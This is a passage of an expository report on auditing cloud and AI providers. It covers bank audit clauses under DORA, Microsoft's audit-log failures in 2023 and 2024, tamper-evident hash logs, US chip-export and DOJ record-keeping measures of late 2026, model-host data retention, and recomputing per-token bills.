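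For now, regulators mostly deal with AI through banks. They were asking banks about AI agents and Chinese-built models, according to a Reuters report cited by Constantin (2026) in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

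Whether a bank can inspect a model host depends largely on the chain of contracts between them. If the bank buys directly from the host for a critical function, their contract must contain the audit clause. If the bank instead buys software from a company that sends its requests to a model host, or uses a model through a cloud provider's service, its contract is with the software company or the cloud provider. Under Article 30, that contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service or important parts of it, and on what conditions. The bank should make the same audit right one of those conditions, because the host may otherwise have no obligation to let the bank's inspectors in.

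A model host that wants critical work from EU banks has a strong reason to accept an inspection clause, because a bank cannot comply with DORA without one. The incentive is weaker for other uses. If a bank classes its AI assistant as non-critical, the host can offer ordinary terms with no right of inspection, and both sides avoid a difficult negotiation. The interest Andries described suggests that some AI companies accept outside scrutiny, but audits by many customers are a different burden from an occasional visit by a supervisor.

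The clause applies less clearly to token bills. EU law requires precise performance targets for critical services, but Article 30 does not mention metering or bills. A bank could argue that "unrestricted" access includes the meter, since token counts record the service it received. The host could reply that the right exists to monitor performance, and that the law's preamble explains it in terms of security and continuity. The host probably has the better argument if only price is at issue. The bank's argument is stronger if the token count also limits its use of the model, because an inflated count could then cut off a critical service early.

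A bank can avoid much of this argument if its audit clause names the meter and usage records and gives it the right to copy them. The host would also need to keep enough text for a recount. Direct oversight is unlikely to help with billing disputes, since the overseers assess technology risks to the financial sector. A bank that finds an overcharge still has to pursue it under the contract, like any other customer.

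## Microsoft's cloud activity logs, 2023 to 2024

A bank with the right to inspect its cloud provider can read only the records that exist. Two past episodes left Microsoft customers without audit logs they needed. These logs record, in time order, who did what on a system. In 2023, spies read email at US government agencies, and most victims lacked the log that would have exposed the spying because Microsoft sold it only with more expensive licences. In 2024, a software fault destroyed some customers' security logs. Companies that rent out AI chips or serve models keep the same kind of logs, and their customers also depend on them.

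### The intrusion into Exchange Online

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private experts. The group, which the panel linked to the Chinese government, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 individuals. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

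The intruders had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes users receive when they log in, and could use it to forge passes. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant the forged passes worked for business accounts too.

Analysts at the State Department noticed the intrusion through the MailItemsAccessed log event. Exchange Online creates this event when someone reads items in a mailbox, and records which application they used. The department had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared these entries with the usual pattern. On 16 June the alert flagged an application that did not normally read the department's mail. It had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself.

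In their advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that they knew of no log or event other than MailItemsAccessed that would have detected the activity. CISA later imitated the intruders' method and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided triggering MailItemsAccessed.

Microsoft supplied that event only to customers of its premium audit product, which the State Department had through its G5 licence. Few other victims, if any, had bought the product. The licence alone would not have been enough. The log is very large, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

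The US Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which first reported that the group had taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft then switched on premium logging for the department, but this recorded only new events. Microsoft had never collected records of earlier events because Commerce did not have the required licence. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs reserved for Microsoft staff. Commerce asked for those logs and received an incomplete set. British victims also lacked the premium logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

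Microsoft's own records also had gaps, and the company could not establish how or when the group stole the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By November it had told the panel that this account was inaccurate, because it had found no dump containing the key. It did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions. Customers had no evidence of their own to check the explanation against, and some may have relied on it when making security decisions.

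### Wider access after 2023

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give more customers access to its logs. It added 30 types of event, including MailItemsAccessed, to the standard tier of its audit product, Purview Audit, and from October it raised that tier's default retention from 90 to 180 days. Under the old default, a customer who discovered an intrusion 120 days after it began would have lost the logs from the first 30 days. In February 2024 CISA announced that every federal civilian agency using Purview Audit would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically.

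Customers who pay more still get more. In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft describes the two tiers roughly as follows:

| | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Default retention | 180 days | One year for email, file-storage and identity records, 180 days for the rest |
| Longest retention | 180 days | Ten years, with a further licence for each user |
| Export | File download or automated transfer | The same, with about twice the transfer capacity |
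| Detail | Thousands of types of event | Some extra fields, such as the sensitivity label on an email that someone opened |

Standard customers can keep their logs beyond the 180-day limit by exporting them continuously and storing them elsewhere. They have to start before they need the records, because exporting doesn't recover entries that have already expired. The same applies to premium customers who want ten-year retention.

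### The log loss of September 2024

A year after the first reforms, Microsoft lost some of the logs it had promised to keep. Its servers run monitoring agents, small programs that collect log entries and upload them to a central store. According to the company's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, engineers had changed the logging service to fix a limit in it. The change could freeze an agent's uploads if the agent received instructions to switch destinations while it was sending data. The agent kept collecting entries in a local store of fixed size, and when the store filled up, new entries overwrote the oldest. Restarting the agent uploaded the entries still in the store, but nobody could recover the overwritten ones.

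The fault began on 2 September at about 23:00 UTC, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. The company took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which consisted of restarting agents or servers periodically. The security company Mitiga listed the dates for each product in *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024):

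| Product | Purpose | Period of incomplete records in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Manages identities and sign-ins | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | Searches logs for threats | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Collects diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Healthcare APIs | Exchange medical data | 7 to 20 September |
| Logic Apps | Automates tasks | 8 to 20 September |
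| Trusted Signing | Signs software | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Builds business applications | 9 to 19 September |
| Virtual Desktop | Provides remote desktops | 14 to 29 September |

The gap in Entra's logs also affected Purview and Defender for Cloud, which receive some of its records. Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to a security breach. Customers could not fully rule out a break-in during those weeks, because the missing sign-in records were part of the evidence they would have used.

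For Trusted Signing, the missing entries also caused Microsoft to undercharge customers. The company was evidently using the same records for security and billing. A fault that duplicated entries could instead have inflated customers' bills, and a customer without its own count might not have noticed.

Microsoft privately notified customers that it had lost log data. Stewart broke the story for Business Insider in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, after seeing one of the notices. The tracking site cloudscout.one's record of another notice, *Multiple Services* (2024), dates from 3 October, four weeks after Microsoft had detected the fault. Only a customer's global administrators and designated privacy readers could open that notice, so a security analyst with neither role would have had to hear about it from a colleague. Cybersecurity Dive quoted a Microsoft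 vice-president, John Sheehan, as saying the company had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing.

### How hashes reveal an altered log

A customer who is told that its log is complete could reasonably ask for proof that nobody has changed it. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, can provide part of that proof. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

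| Entry | Event | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, Ana logs in | Entry 1 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 09:05, Ana opens the payroll file | Entry 2 and 3f9a | b271 |
| 3 | 09:07, Ana downloads the file | Entry 3 and b271 | 60ce |
| 4 | 09:30, Ana logs out | Entry 4 and 60ce | d815 |

Suppose the customer saves the last hash, d815, on its own computer, and someone at the provider later deletes entry 3. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, so its hash is calculated from entry 4 and b271 and is no longer d815. Editing entry 2 would change its hash and every later one. In either case, the customer can detect the change by recalculating the chain and comparing the last hash with its saved copy.

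The comparison works only because the customer saved a hash. A provider that controls the whole chain can delete an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a log with no visible fault. The customer also has to save hashes often, since the provider can still rewrite any entry added after the last saved hash.

Checking a chain requires reading every entry, which is slow when a log has millions and a problem when some belong to other customers. An append-only log can avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. For example, with four entries, A to D, the computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into a hash called AB and those of C and D into CD. It then combines AB and CD into a single hash for the whole log, called the root, which the customer saves.

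A proof of inclusion shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that C is there, the provider sends the customer the hash of D and the hash AB. The customer hashes its own copy of C, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the final hash equals the saved root, C is in the log. For a log of a million entries, the provider sends only about 20 hashes, and the customer never sees anyone else's entries.

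A proof of consistency shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the provider adds entries E and F, publishes a new root, and sends the customer the combined hash EF. The customer combines its saved root with EF, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If someone had altered B in the meantime, the provider could not produce a value that made the result match.

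A dishonest provider could still show one log to the customer and a different one to an auditor. Each log would pass both tests. The customer and the auditor can catch this by comparing roots, which is easier if the provider publishes them or sends them to an independent witness.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these calculations can detect an event that nobody recorded. The Commerce Department's log could have had a valid hash chain in June 2023 and still lacked the MailItemsAccessed entries. In September 2024, entries disappeared from the agents' local stores before they reached the central log, so hashes calculated there would not have covered them.

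Serial numbers would help detect faults like the one in 2024. If each agent numbers its entries as it creates them, a jump from 5,200 to 5,900 in the central log shows that 699 are missing. However, events that the software never records get no number, and a provider that wanted to hide something could number only the entries it meant to keep.

Customers can also compare records to find missing logs. Mitiga advised them to look for unusual drops in log volume, even if Microsoft had not warned them. From February to November 2025, some Entra sign-in events did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that searches for suspicious logins. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026), the events were available in Entra throughout, so a customer who compared the two products' records could have found the gap. Microsoft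 disclosed the fault in March 2026, more than three months after deploying a fix.

Outsiders can test a log by performing actions that should appear in it. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles 2026) describes such a test, run at the monitoring company Datadog on Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, then searched for the events that Microsoft's documentation listed. Four types were missing, including the one that should appear when somebody removes an agent's login requirement. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in later tests two of them appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

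Datadog sells log monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but any customer with the software can repeat the test. The test's main limit is that testers can check only for events they can cause. They cannot make one of the provider's employees open a customer's files to check whether the log records it.

### Integrity features at the large clouds

The three largest cloud companies all offer customers some protection against log tampering. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's account, can produce an hourly file containing the hashes of the logs it has delivered. Amazon signs each file and links it to the previous one, and customers can check the chain with a standard command. Google lets customers lock a log store so that nobody can shorten its retention period. Microsoft customers can export logs to storage that blocks changes for a set time, and the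 company also sells a separate append-only ledger that issues receipts for its entries.

These features work best against a customer's own dishonest employee or a thief with an administrator's password. They are weaker against the provider, which runs the storage and holds the signing keys. A customer can reduce its dependence on the provider by copying the hashes to a system outside the provider's control, preferably as soon as they arrive.

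### Fields, retention and export

An auditor of a compute provider should begin with the contents of each log entry. At a minimum, it should identify:

- when the event happened, and when the entry reached the log
- the account or access key, the application and the network address behind it
- the action, the data or machine it affected, and whether it succeeded
- whether the person acting worked for the customer or the provider
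- a serial number that the recording software assigned at the source.

The log field identifying the application exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion, because the intruders' access tokens were otherwise valid. Providers may resist recording their own employees' access, but the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that every access to customers' business data, including access by the provider, produce a log available to the customer. Logs of prompts and AI agents' actions would need additional fields.

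The panel also proposed that providers keep such logs for at least six months by default. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some valuable types. Six months is short for an audit. If an accounting firm starts examining the previous calendar year in January and the provider keeps logs for 180 days, the entries from before July are gone. An auditor should therefore ask for retention that covers the whole audit period, the time needed to do the work and the time allowed for disputing a bill.

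Customers need the right to export complete logs automatically, with any hashes and signatures, in a format that other software can read. Exports have to keep up with new entries. The contract should also let customers collect their logs after the provider suspends or closes their account, since they may need them to challenge that decision. An auditor can test the export by comparing a week of logs with a list of actions the customer knows it took.

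### Who should pay for logs

CISA says technology companies should give customers good audit logs "at no extra charge" and without extra setup. The 2023 intrusion supports this principle, because Microsoft's faults let the intruders in and customers had to pay extra for the log that exposed the intrusion. A provider that sells such logs separately also earns money from customers' worries about its own security. The Cyber Safety Review Board said providers should stop selling these logs separately.

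Logs cost money, however, and a provider that cannot charge for them separately will probably raise its basic price. Customers who never read their logs would then subsidise those who do. A customer that generates a million one-kilobyte entries a day accumulates about 180 gigabytes in 180 days, which costs roughly $4 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Indexing the entries for fast searches costs much more, as does paying analysts to read them.

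The US government now gives more weight to the cost of logging. Under a 2021 rule, federal agencies had to keep Microsoft audit logs for twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in cheaper, slower storage. Many federal security leaders found the rule expensive and difficult to apply, according to GovCIO's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew it in May 2026 with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), which tells agencies to monitor their networks effectively while containing costs. Agencies must now submit new logging plans built around continuous monitoring and threat investigation, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

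The new policy covers which logs agencies should collect, so it does not settle whether providers may charge for them. Cost is a fair reason to limit free logging to the most useful events, such as access to customers' data, and to charge for long retention and advanced searches. Microsoft's 2026 tiers come fairly close to this for email, since the standard tier now includes the MailItemsAccessed event.

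## Records of chip use and AI actions: two US measures of late 2026

In late 2026 the US government adopted two measures under which records of AI use serve as evidence for the state. A Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, requires data centres abroad to find out who is behind the companies that rent their AI chips. A Justice Department memo of 3 December tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records can show what its AI did. Both documents call AI "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 prescribes. Under both measures, much of the evidence is records that the company under scrutiny made itself.

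### Whom the chip rule covers

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a new rule narrows this position. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the change and wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

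The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still regulates hardware. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. A foreign company is in this group if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts. The bureau will judge licence applications case by case.

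A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence, because the rule covers changes of use. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face export restrictions, which could leave them unable to buy more chips. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, is exempt. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

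Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The threshold therefore equals 750 such chips, a small fraction of the tens of thousands in a data centre that trains the most advanced models.

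Data centres count as one if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a unit, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

### What a data centre must know about its customers

The licence requirement depends on what a company knows. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects "robust due diligence" from data centres. The data centres must find out whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

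A customer's name and address don't always show who owns it. Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to two California companies with Chinese parents. One was among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other had changed its name after its parent was blacklisted.

An operator that wanted to prove its compliance would probably need at least these records:

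- an inventory of its chips by model and site, with a description of the links between sites
- allocation records that show how many chips each customer could use, and when
- documents that trace each customer's ownership to its ultimate parent, with the date of each check
- contracts that require customers to disclose any resale, because the rule also covers indirect access
- evidence that a customer claiming the exemption really runs a recommender system.

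Outsiders can check ownership documents against the copies in company registers, though not every register names the people behind a company. An inspector can count chips. Allocation records are harder to check because the operator's own software produces them.

Commerce had already asked for similar records in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must have rigorous "Know Your Customer" procedures (identity checks) to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must describe these procedures to Commerce and list intended remote users in certain countries, including China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An outside laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the US. Commerce therefore gets independent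 evidence about the chips but relies on the applicant to name the remote users.

### Estimating the size of a job from the bill

In 2024, before the rule, Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off their access. They compared this to the role of banks in fighting money laundering, where banks check identities and record payments on the state's behalf.

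A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. At a minimum, it has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that these are likely to be enough to estimate the type of job, such as training a large model or serving one to users, and how much computing it used. Estimating the amount of computing is called compute accounting.

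Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the job achieves 40% of that speed on average, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is about a third of the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. Heim and colleagues used that order as their case study, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

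| Input | Provider's source | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Inventory and allocation records | The manufacturer's sales records, a count on site, or the electricity supply, since this many chips need more than 10 megawatts |
| 10^15 operations a second | The chip's specification | The same published specification, though the speed depends on the number format the job uses |
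| 40% utilisation | Monitoring software | Very little without access to the machines, except whether the figure is plausible |
| 90 days | Start and end times on the bill | The customer's contract, invoices and payments |

Payments are useful evidence because they are also recorded outside the provider. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the customer owes about $43 million, and the payment should appear in both companies' accounts and in their banks' records. A provider that hid half of the job would have to explain why it was paid for all of it.

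Utilisation is the hardest input to check, but a moderate error in it does not change the result much. At 30% the total is 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it is 3.9 × 10^25. The job would fall below the EU's threshold only if utilisation were under 13%, and few customers would pay $43 million for chips and use so little of their capacity. The number format could matter more, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the bill does not show which the customer used.

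A customer can also divide a job between providers. If two companies each rent out 5,000 of the chips, each sees a job of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations and doesn't know about the other company's part unless somebody combines their records. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem for methods that identify types of job.

Compute accounting would only partly show whether an operator complies with the chip rule. The rule's threshold concerns the amount of hardware customers can use, so the number of chips matters more than total operations. Billing data also may not show whether a job qualifies for the recommender exemption. Heim and colleagues wrote that providers could not verify more detailed properties of a job, such as the kind of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. An operator might be able to tell that a Chinese retailer is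 not training a large model, but it would have to rely on the retailer's word, or inspect the software, to know that the model recommends products.

### When the state relies on records it cannot check

Heim and colleagues wanted records from compute providers partly because governments depended on AI developers' own reports, which developers had growing reasons to distort. Compute providers have reasons to distort their records too. A data centre operator that rents 2,000 chips to one Chinese company could lose a large customer by reporting the rental, so it might instead record four local companies with 500 chips each. The totals for chips, hours and payments would still be consistent because only the customer names would be false.

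Officials who receive such records regularly may also come to assume that the records are accurate. They would then see few reports of Chinese customers as a sign that the rule works, when it could equally mean that operators have learned what to write. The risk is greater if the provider and the customer belong to the same corporate group, because their records are then not independent.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's text makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator could therefore also worry that honest records of past customers will become evidence against it.

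False records are still more useful to an investigator than none, because whoever invents them must keep them consistent with the records of banks, chip sellers and electricity companies, and risks prosecution for lying. Officials can also choose a few data centres at random and check their records against the machines. Inspections abroad usually need the host government's cooperation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security is trying to encourage by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Without inspections, the records are good evidence of how much hardware an operator runs but rather weak evidence of who uses it.

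### The Justice Department memo

The second measure is a Department of Justice memo that concerns what AI systems do. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. These companies include compute providers and most of their customers. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges, so a good programme can help a company under investigation.

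Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If the deal later leads to a federal investigation, the DOJ memo tells prosecutors to ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of what the system did. Its sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation starts.

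Under the memo, prosecutors should also examine a company's choice of zero data retention, where the model host does not store prompts and outputs. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence. An advertising firm that uses a model to suggest slogans could answer these questions more easily than a bank whose agent approves loans.

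Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the nine-page memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records. Poor records are not a crime under the memo, and a finding that a company's controls are deficient does not prove criminal intent under most laws. Prosecutors may also give credit to a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it. Companies will still have a strong incentive to keep records, since early detection is hard to prove without them.

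Prosecutors deciding whether a log is "reliable" face the same problem as the export officials. A company that writes its own log can edit it, and a company that expects an investigation has a motive to do so. Tamper-evident logs like those described for cloud activity would help, provided someone outside the company holds the hashes. Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the memo, said companies should "welcome independent testing", according to the Department of Justice.

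The EU AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act sets a minimum in advance for a limited group of systems, while American prosecutors will judge any company's records afterwards. Neither approach requires a full copy of every prompt, and logs kept for only six months may be gone by the time an investigation starts a year after the event.

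### What model hosts keep

A company can't count on its model host to have a reliable record of its AI's actions. Hosts keep text mainly to detect abuse, and they usually delete it well before an investigator would ask for it. OpenAI's standard developer terms in 2025 let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and customers needed its approval for zero data retention. Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its systems flagged a breach of its usage rules.

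Providers generally keep usage records longer than the text of prompts and responses. These records can show that an account sent 4,000 tokens to a certain model at 02:14 and received 900. That helps with billing, but a prosecutor couldn't learn from it what an AI agent offered a supplier.

Export arrangements vary by product. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered large business customers an automated feed of records from their chat products. Amazon let customers of Bedrock, its service for running models, save full requests and responses to their own storage. This setting was off by default, so customers had to turn it on in advance, as with Microsoft's audit logs. Developers who connect directly to a model can save every prompt and answer as it passes through their own software, so they don't need an export for those.

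### Keeping nothing or keeping records

Privacy is a serious reason for a host to keep nothing. A host cannot leak, sell or train on text it no longer has, and nobody can steal that text from it. Hospitals and law firms send models information that other people entrusted to them, and European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how US prosecutors will treat companies that chose short retention because of privacy laws.

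Stored text can also end up in court. *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a copyright case in which one side had to hand over all the prompts and outputs that its investigators and witnesses had used, including unsuccessful attempts. In May 2025 a court hearing another copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including private chats deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit. The requirement lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect developers with zero data retention agreements.

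Records, however, may be the only way for people to prove that an AI system harmed them, or for a wrongly accused company to clear itself. The court that Cox and Dabdoub describe objected to selective disclosure because a side that shows only its successful prompts gives a misleading picture. A prosecutor could raise the same objection against a company that keeps only flattering records.

Zero data retention applies to the host, so the customer may still have evidence. The table uses the example of the agent that changed a supplier's contract and assumes that the company kept its own logs.

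| Question for the company | Evidence | After the host deletes its text |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff tell the agent to do? | Instructions and settings | The company still has them |
| Who allowed it to change prices? | Permissions and approvals | The company still has them |
| What did the model answer? | Outputs, including commands to other software | Only the company's copy remains |
| What did the agent actually do? | The sent email and the booked order | The supplier and the email provider have copies |
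| What reasoning preceded the answer? | Reasoning tokens, often hidden from customers | Probably lost |

The company can therefore reconstruct most of what happened. For sensitive work, this seems better than having the host keep everything, since the company already holds the confidential data and can decide who sees it. But it also means that the party under investigation holds the evidence. If the company edits an embarrassing output, the host has no copy to compare it with.

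A host could reduce this problem by keeping a hash of each request and answer after deleting the text. The company would later produce its copy, and an investigator would hash it and compare the result with the host's hash. The host would need to add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and give the company that value. Otherwise, anyone could guess a short answer such as "approved" and test whether its hash matched. Serial numbers would show whether the company had left out any requests. The host would still learn nothing about the contract or its price from the hashes.

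This method protects the record but does not prove that the host deleted the text. The customer must trust the host or rely on an auditor, unless the host uses a system that prevents its own staff from reading the text. The method also leaves a gap for hidden reasoning, because a hash could confirm the reasoning only if somebody had kept it. For high-risk work, a customer might ask the host to store an encrypted copy that only the customer's key can open.

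## Per-token bills and whether a customer can recompute them

Model hosts also bill from their usage records. The arithmetic is simple, but to check a bill, a customer has to confirm three things: that the price is the one agreed (the rate), that the requests used that many tokens (the quantity), and that the customer made those requests (the entitlement). Customers can check the rate mostly by themselves, and the entitlement if they keep good logs. The quantity is much harder to check, and most of the research on token bills is about it.

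### Rate, quantity and entitlement

| Check | What the customer compares | Whether the customer can do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The prices on the bill with the published or negotiated prices | Yes, if the bill shows how many tokens the host charged at each price |
| Quantity | The billed tokens with the tokens the model processed | Roughly, for the prompt and the visible answer, if the host publishes its method of splitting text. No, for hidden reasoning |
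| Entitlement | The billed requests with the requests the customer sent | Yes, if the customer logs every request and the bill lists them individually |

A host usually has several rates. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Cached tokens, which belong to text that the host has recently processed and can reuse, cost less. Many hosts also give a discount of about half on batches of requests that can wait up to a day. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, recomputed bills with this formula:

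cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

For a set of test questions sent to GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI reported 139,025 input tokens, 67,705 of them cached, and 201,060 output tokens. Its list prices per million tokens were $2.50 for uncached input, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, the uncached input cost about $0.18, the cached input $0.08 and the output $2.01. The total of $2.27 matched what OpenAI charged.

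Lin and colleagues then sent the same questions through ten resellers. Eight charged the amount implied by their published prices and reported token counts, but one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8%. Customers could have found both overcharges by doing the same calculation in a spreadsheet. The cause could be an undisclosed fee, an outdated price page or a mistake. The researchers anonymised the resellers and describe the results as a snapshot.

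A reseller can pass this check and still be expensive. Seven of the ten reported no cached tokens for GPT-4o, so the researchers calculated the expected cost without a cache discount. If the model's developer had given a reseller that discount, which was worth a little under 4% in the OpenAI example, the customer would not have known. One reseller reported about 365,000 output tokens, 82% more than OpenAI's own service, and its bill matched the formula exactly. Its answers may have been longer, it may have used another model or other settings, or its count may have been wrong. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because it starts from the reseller's count.

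A host's right to charge for a call can be in doubt even when the host is honest. Someone may have used a stolen access key, or the customer's own program may have resent a request after a timeout and been charged for both attempts. AI agents make these charges harder to check because they decide which calls to make after the customer has approved the task, so the customer may have no list of its own to compare with the bill.

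*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious error. Suppose an agent makes two calls through a reseller, one of 8,000 tokens and one of 2,000. The reseller drops the receipt for the second call and includes the first receipt twice. The bill is then for 16,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Each receipt is genuine and the receipts add up to the total billed, so an auditor who checks only the receipts and the sum will approve the bill.

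The proposed remedy, TokenProv, gives every call its own serial number. The customer signs an authorisation that limits calls, retries and total spending. Whenever one company passes a call to the next, both sign a record of the handover. The auditor then matches the calls that the host accepted with the receipts on the bill, one to one. In the example, this would show that the first call appears twice and the second is missing. The host could also send its copy of the missing record directly to the auditor, so the reseller could not hide the omission by keeping its own invoice consistent.

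TokenProv is only a prototype. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to pass off a false bill with valid signatures. But a signature doesn't show that the token count is correct, because a host can sign an inflated count. To check the count, Du and colleagues add either a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of the computation.

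Even without such a system, the three checks can narrow a dispute. In the July dispute, the bill was 15 million tokens above the customer's estimate. Suppose the host's detailed records show that 12 million of these were reasoning tokens and 3 million came from requests missing from the customer's log. The customer then finds that one of its programs re-sent requests after timeouts, which explains the 3 million. It might still argue that the host should not charge for failed requests, but that is a question about the contract. Only the 12 million reasoning tokens are left in dispute.

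### Billing formats

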